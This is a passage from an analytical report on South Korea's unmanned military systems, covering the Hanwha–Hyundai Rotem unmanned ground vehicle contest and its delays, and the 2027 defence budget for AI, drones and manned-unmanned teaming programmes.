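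The companies then argued about whether Hanwha had changed its vehicle. Hanwha had taken back one of the two vehicles it submitted for testing and kept it for more than a year. Hyundai Rotem said Hanwha could have improved the vehicle during that time, while Hanwha said it had used the vehicle for outside events and had not tampered with it, according to 최 (2026), in *한화에어로 vs 현대로템...다목적무인차량 사업자 7월말 선정*. The scoring change made this question more important because an upgrade could now raise a score above the proposal, which the ceiling had prevented.

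DAPA had civilian experts inspect the equipment, and they found no changes. This answered the complaint about fairness, but it also meant that the software under test was more than a year old, although regular updates are one of the main advantages of such a vehicle. Hanwha says its AI now takes about five seconds to find, track and assess a target for the operator, down from about 30. Improvements of that kind do not count in a contest that freezes the software.

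### From the March tests to the contract

Hyundai Rotem did not take part when the comparison tests began on 3 March 2026, and Hanwha completed them alone. Hyundai Rotem had also asked DAPA to compare remote-control distances beyond what the military required. In early April, as concern about the delay grew, Hyundai Rotem joined the evaluation.

Both companies submitted prices on 24 June. The contract was small for both, but it would begin South Korea's first mass production of an unmanned ground weapon and could help the winner export. Yang's *'Hanwha Aerospace vs. Hyundai Rotem' Showdown* cited a forecast that the world market for such systems would grow from 6.6 trillion won in 2025 to 19 trillion won by 2035. That expected growth helps explain why neither company gave way easily.

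A DAPA committee chose the Arion-SMET on 16 July, and DAPA formally notified Hanwha on 28 July. Hanwha hoped to sign the production contract in August, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET Wins Military Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle Project*. The two sides signed it on 4 September. By then Hanwha had exhibited a fourth-generation vehicle, the Grunt.

Deliveries should start in 2027. Some reports give 2028 as the target for fielding, as in the headline of 이데일리's *한화에어로, 軍 다목적 무인차량 사업 따냈다…2028년 전력화 목표* (2026). 이 reported the same day that DAPA would place the vehicles with the Army and Marine Corps from 2027 to 2028, so 2028 is when deliveries should finish. After the signing, Bahk reported staged deliveries to infantry units from 2027, as did 최 in *한화, K9·천무 무인화 추진…2030년 UGV 풀라인업 구축* (2026). Deliveries early in 2027 seem unlikely because Hanwha has to set up the assembly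 area at its Changwon plant that year.

### How much time the dispute cost

The contract came five years and nine months after the trial order:

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Trial order to delivery | November 2020 to July 2021 | 7 months |
| Delivery to the main tender | July 2021 to April 2024 | 33 months |
| Tender to the end of Army tests | April 2024 to February 2025 | 10 months |
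| End of tests to selection | February 2025 to July 2026 | 17 months |
| Selection to contract | July to September 2026 | 2 months |

DAPA had planned to choose a supplier in the first half of 2025. The dispute therefore delayed the choice by at least a year, and perhaps by 16 months if DAPA could have decided soon after the Army's tests. Even without the dispute, DAPA would probably have needed more than four years to get from the trial order to a production contract.

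The longest stage was the 33 months between the delivery of the trial vehicles and the tender. The Army needed some of that time to have soldiers try the vehicles and to work out what it wanted. The rest is the best available measure of the delay that the ordinary procurement route caused, though changes in priorities or funding may also have contributed. Integrated requirements planning could shorten this stage for future systems.

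The dispute explains only part of the delay in deliveries. 뉴스토마토 put that delay at about two years, which matches the move from December 2026 to 2028. The original plan allowed about 18 months from selection to the end of production, while the new one allows up to 28 months from the contract. Money may be one reason, since the budget included only about 3% of what DAPA had requested for the vehicle (김, 2026, *"수출 정조준"… K방산, 홀대에도 국내 무인전력 수주경쟁*).

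Faster planning would not have prevented the scoring dispute, but certification might have. Both vehicles had passed the Army's tests by February 2025, so under certification DAPA could have ordered some of each. The current certification proposal, however, covers only drones. In March 2026 DAPA's commissioner, Lee Yong-chul, suggested penalties for companies that deliberately delay a project. These would require a change in the law and did not apply to this contest. They could discourage a bidder from boycotting tests, but DAPA would also have to state its scoring rules in the tender, before any company knows which rule would help it win.

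## The budget and schedule record

The National Assembly passed the 2027 defence budget on 2 December 2026. It includes 721.3 billion won for AI and manned-unmanned systems, 45.2% more than the 496.8 billion won for 2026, according to *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정* (이, 2026). This total is only a rough guide to how much equipment units will receive, because it covers more than manned-unmanned teaming and the government proposed almost no 2027 money for some of the machines the forces have been waiting for.

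### What the ministry counts

The ministry's yearly budget announcement includes a figure for "AI-based manned-unmanned complex combat systems". The 2026 figure included the upgrade of the guard system at the General Outposts near the northern border, according to GBP's *South Korea Grows Defence Budget to Cater for Future Threats* (2025). Cameras that alert a patrol may well save soldiers, but they are very different from manned-unmanned teaming such as a tank commander directing a drone.

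The government also uses a broader budget figure that includes AI, robots and drones. *국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영* (최, 2026) reported that the 2027 proposal raised this figure from about 800 billion to 1.2 trillion won. The proposal set aside 50 billion won for the guard system and 169.9 billion won for robots that find and remove explosives.

A third budget figure, for drones and defences against them, rises 14.1% to 774.6 billion won in 2027. The total includes 67.3 billion won for the "500,000 drone warriors" training policy and funding for K-Blue UAS, the certification scheme for commercial drones.

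These figures cannot simply be added together. For 2026, the ministry's teaming and drone figures total almost 1.2 trillion won, well above the 800 billion won in the government's wider count. Either the categories overlap or the wider count leaves out some drone spending.

Some AI spending is also hard to classify. The 2027 budget includes 56.5 billion won for developing military semiconductors and 28.5 billion won for trials of "physical AI", meaning machines that would take over transport, base security and the handling of dangerous materials. In August 2026 the ministry launched 20 projects worth 40 billion won to adapt civilian AI for military use, according to Kim's *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* (2026). MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects* (2025) noted that the ministry gave no full breakdown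 of its AI activities when it presented its 2026 proposal.

### Two figures for 2026

The narrower teaming figure has the clearest record, but it has two values for 2026:

| Budget year | Billion won | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 191.5 | Base for comparison in the 2026 proposal |
| 2026 | 340.2 | Government proposal, September 2025 |
| 2026 | 496.8 | Base for comparison in the 2027 budget |
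| 2027 | 772.7 | Government proposal, September 2026 |
| 2027 | 721.3 | Budget as passed, December 2026 |

The second 2026 figure is 156.6 billion won (46%) higher than the first. The difference remains unexplained, though other budget figures make some causes less likely than others.

The Assembly could have added the money when it approved the 2026 budget. Chen's *South Korea Boosts 2026 Defense Budget, Ramps Up Munitions Procurement* names teaming as a major investment in the approved budget. But a 46% increase for teaming would have been unusual, because the Assembly cut overall weapons spending that year. The government had asked for 20.17 trillion won for force improvement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's Defense Budget Sees Largest Increase in 7 Years* (2025), and the final figure was 19.97 trillion.

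From 2027 the government also counts the administration of conscription in the defence budget. On this basis the 2026 budget is 67.7 trillion won instead of 65.9 trillion. The change left the force improvement budget almost the same, so it cannot have added much new weapons money to the teaming figure. It did add about 1.3 trillion won to running costs, and some of that might count as teaming.

Perhaps the most likely cause is that the ministry widened the category. The 2025 figure was for "AI-based Manned-Unmanned Teaming projects". A year later, the figure covered the development and deployment of AI-based systems as well as teaming systems, according to MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026). Both descriptions are English summaries of Korean statements, so the change in wording is weak evidence of a wider category.

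Spending rose almost fourfold between 2025 and 2027 if the 191.5 billion and 721.3 billion won figures measure the same thing. The two annual increases that the ministry reported, 78% for the 2026 proposal and 45.2% for 2027, would instead bring spending to about 2.6 times its 2025 level. The second estimate is safer because each increase compares figures from a single announcement. Both increases came under Lee's government. The basic plan's effect on spending in its first two years cannot be measured without matching figures for 2023 and 2024.

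### Teaming and the rest of the weapons budget

The force improvement budget for 2027 is 22.29 trillion won. If all the teaming money came from this budget, teaming would account for 3.2% of it, up from 2.5% in 2026. The government had proposed 3.4%. The share could be lower because some of the money may come from the budget for running costs.

The government proposed 3.3 trillion won for the KF-21 fighter in 2027, up from 1.4 trillion. That increase was about two and a half times the whole teaming figure. It made up about 69% of the proposed growth in force improvement, while teaming accounted for about 10%. The proposal also raised funding for the Chunmoo launcher's unguided 230 mm rockets from 180.3 billion won to 550.4 billion.

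The 2026 budget proposal allocates 8.9 trillion won to the three-axis system for responding to North Korean missiles, about 26 times the amount for manned-unmanned teaming.

The ministry could still be pursuing its goal despite the low share, because small drones cost far less than fighters and development usually costs less than mass production. Some of the fighter money also supports teaming indirectly, because Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), which makes the KF-21, wants the fighter's pilots to direct unmanned aircraft. But the money for the crewed aircraft is coming much sooner. The Air Force is to receive 40 KF-21s by 2028 and another 80 by 2032, according to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* (2026), while the unmanned aircraft KAI plans to pair with them are still in development.

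The 2027 budget also pays for the people a smaller conscript force would need. The lowest-ranking non-commissioned officers will earn about 3 million won a month, and the signing bonus for short-term service rises from 10 million to 12 million won. The number of standing reservists will grow from 3,700 to 7,000. These measures address the shortage of career soldiers directly and do not depend on unmanned systems arriving on time.

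### What the Assembly changed

The government asked for a defence budget of 73.28 trillion won. The Assembly cut 814.4 billion won and added 192.6 billion, leaving 72.66 trillion, according to 함 (2026), in *하사 1호봉 월 보수 300만원 수준으로... 내년 국방예산 사상 첫 70조원 돌파*.

More than half of the cuts came from a new exchange-rate assumption. The government had budgeted for 1,490 won to the dollar, and the final budget uses 1,360, so the forces can buy the same imported equipment for fewer won.

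The Assembly still cut teaming more deeply than weapons spending in general, by 6.7% from the proposal compared with 1.9% for force improvement as a whole. It cut funding for another priority, taking over wartime command of South Korean forces from the United States, by about 2% from the request, which *South Korea's defence budget to exceed USD50 billion for first time* (P and Sankar, 2026) put at 12.17 trillion won. Heavier reliance on imports would explain the larger cut to teaming, but the published totals do not show whether teaming relies on them more than other areas do.

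The Assembly raised funding for drone swarm research from 100 million won to 15.1 billion. But 박 (2026) reported in *KF-21·아파치 예산 늘었는데…GOP·자폭드론은 왜 깎였나* that the November budget review cut funding for guard posts and suicide drones while increasing it for the KF-21 and Apache helicopters. The guard posts matter especially for force design because the ministry's plan to shrink their garrison depends on the new surveillance system.

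### Deep cuts to individual programmes

Some drone and robot programmes lost most of their funding before the proposal reached the Assembly. Yoo Yong-won, a member of the Assembly's defence committee from the opposition People Power Party, obtained the figures from DAPA. They appeared in Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026):

| Programme | DAPA's request (billion won) | Government proposal (billion won) | Share granted |
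|---|---|---|---|
| Multipurpose unmanned vehicle | 8.8 | 0.35 | 4% |
| Coastal surveillance drone | 43.4 | 0.24 | 0.6% |
| Rifle-firing drone | 10.3 | 4.3 | 42% |
| Medium-range loitering munitions from abroad | 40.3 | 38.4 | 95% |

A loitering munition, or suicide drone, circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The shares in the table are calculated from the amounts requested and granted, and they differ slightly from the newspaper's percentages, such as 3% for the unmanned vehicle.

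Critics concluded that the military talks about future warfare while neglecting South Korean manufacturers. They pointed out that the military had already bought 180 Warmate loitering munitions from Poland and was now protecting the budget for another foreign purchase. Yoo called unmanned systems a matter of life and death for soldiers and complained that "the government's response remains slow".

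Another possible explanation is that some drones performed poorly in tests. According to Financial News' *Domestic Unmanned Systems Draw Strong Interest Despite Being Undervalued* (2026), both models in the 2026 competition for a rifle-firing drone failed to meet the performance requirements. DAPA's evaluation of a coastal surveillance drone stopped when the aircraft did not meet the standards. That programme had already faced controversy over Chinese-made equipment in 2024.

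Holding back production money makes sense when there is no suitable product to buy, and a large coastal drone budget could have sat unused for a year. But failed tests do not explain the size of every cut, since the rifle-firing drone kept 42% of its requested budget and the coastal drone kept less than 1%.

The foreign purchase also has a practical justification, because it gets a weapon to the troops sooner, though it gives domestic companies less chance to improve theirs. In August 2026 a medium-sized suicide drone that South Korea was developing crashed four seconds after take-off during a test at sea.

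The charge of neglect is too broad, because the medium-altitude reconnaissance drone (MUAV), a South Korean aircraft, has 61.1 billion won in the final 2027 budget. The proposed cuts to the three domestic programmes in the table came to about 58 billion won, roughly a fifth of the proposed increase in the total for manned-unmanned teaming, so that total could grow quickly even as these programmes lost nearly all their money.

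### Paying for the unmanned vehicle

Timing may explain the cut to the multipurpose unmanned vehicle. The cabinet approved the budget proposal on 1 September 2026, three days before DAPA signed the production contract with Hanwha Aerospace. Hanwha must also set up its assembly area in 2027, so officials may have expected few bills that year. Poor test results cannot explain the cut, because the Army had found both competing models suitable for combat use.

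Hanwha said it would prepare for mass production as planned despite the cut. Financial News expected the programme to continue without interruption because it is under contract, but it still needs annual funding. The proposed 350 million won for 2027 is less than 1% of the first phase's total budget of 49.6 billion won. Deliveries in 2027 will be difficult unless money remains from earlier years or DAPA pays most of the price in 2028. It is unclear whether the Assembly restored any of the money.

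A planned follow-on project is worth 500 billion won, about ten times the first phase, and would have a much greater effect on how many units receive the vehicle. It would also show the government's commitment better than one year's cut of 8.5 billion won does. If the Army wants to avoid a gap in production after 2028, it will have little time to learn from the first vehicles before deciding on the larger order.

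### Progress on land, in the air and at sea

Other programmes range from drones nearing service to tanks that companies expect to develop in the 2030s. In *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons*, Kim (2026) described several of the later ones. DAPA clearly pays for some of the programmes below, while for others the split between public and company money is not clear:

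| Programme | Planned date | Status in late 2026 | Who pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipurpose unmanned vehicle | Deliveries 2027 to 2028 | Production contract signed | DAPA | Financial News |
| MUAV reconnaissance drone | Late 2027 to 2028 | Development complete | DAPA | The Korea Times |
| Coastal surveillance drone | Not clear | Purchase evaluation halted | DAPA | Financial News |
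| LIG D&A's 12 m unmanned vessel | By 2027 | In development | Not clear | 최 |
| Hanwha Systems' 30-ton unmanned combat vessel | Not clear | Launched in June 2026 | Company | 최 |
| KAI's fighter and drone teams | Not clear | In development | Not clear | 최 |
| Next-generation teaming tank | Development in early to mid-2030s | Early work by Hyundai Rotem and state institutes | Not clear | Kim |
| K9A3 howitzer | Mid-2030s | In development | Not clear | Kim |

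The MUAV is one of the programmes closest to service. The ministry has moved its deployment forward by about a year, but development began more than 20 years ago. The drone will extend the forces' ability to watch North Korea, but like the American Reaper, it is not a manned-unmanned team on its own.

Companies are testing control systems for unmanned vessels before the Navy has a fleet to use them. LIG D&A, a defence company that has developed unmanned vessels since 2015, is building a 12 m model to patrol forward naval bases and major ports. In May 2026, the company controlled four smaller vessels of different types through one system. 최 reported that the vessels exchanged data with a simulator by satellite and worked through two scenarios, one against ships crossing the maritime border with North Korea and one against a submarine. The company says its system cut the time from detection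 to attack by 90%. That result comes from the company's own partly simulated demonstration, so it does not show how the vessels would perform under jamming or in rough seas.

Hanwha Systems built its larger combat vessel with its own money. A company that funds its own development can start before the Joint Chiefs set a requirement, and can hope to recover the cost through exports. Romania, Canada and Finland have asked for information about Hanwha Aerospace's unmanned ground vehicle. But the Navy can't operate a company's prototype until DAPA buys it, and the Navy may eventually require a different vessel.

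KAI already makes fighters, helicopters and drones, but Shin Dong-hak, a vice president at the company, said it still has to develop the technology to connect them. This technology is the most important part of a manned-unmanned team, and Kim's 2023 paper found that South Korea was neglecting it. KAI is working on one system for fighters and another for its light armed helicopter.

Hyundai Rotem wants its future tank to launch its own drones and to control unmanned tanks, smaller ground vehicles and walking robots at the same time. The company expects to develop the system in the early to mid-2030s, so units would probably receive it after the plan's period ends in 2032.

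Ordinary automation of the K9 howitzer may reduce the need for soldiers sooner than unmanned vehicles do. Hanwha Aerospace expects to finish the K9A2, which has a self-loading turret and a crew of three or fewer, in 2026. Its successor, the K9A3, should eventually operate without a crew. The K9A2 does not need a remote operator or a data link, which are two of the main weaknesses of unmanned vehicles.

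### The first deadlines

The first horizon of Defense Innovation 4.0 is 2027, the year the ministry's AI roadmap also set for semi-autonomous combat vehicles and boats. If current schedules hold, the forces could have their first unmanned ground vehicles by the end of 2027, along with LIG D&A's patrol vessel and perhaps the first MUAVs. Units would have little time left that year to gain experience with them. Judging by the government's proposal, the ground vehicle has the weakest 2027 funding of the three.

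Yoon's government set an even earlier target at a 2024 meeting of the presidential defence innovation committee. It promised to more than double the number of drones by 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jang Hojin, Director of National Security Office, "Double the Number of Drones by 2026"*. It also wanted to raise spending on upgrades to existing weapons from about 1% to about 5% of the force improvement budget.

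The drone target is as hard for outsiders to check as the 2040 target. The upgrade target should be easier to follow, since 5% of the 2027 force improvement budget would be about 1.1 trillion won, compared with about 220 billion won at the old rate. But the teaming total combines new equipment with improvements to existing systems, so its rapid growth does not show whether the forces are spending enough to keep their machines up to date.
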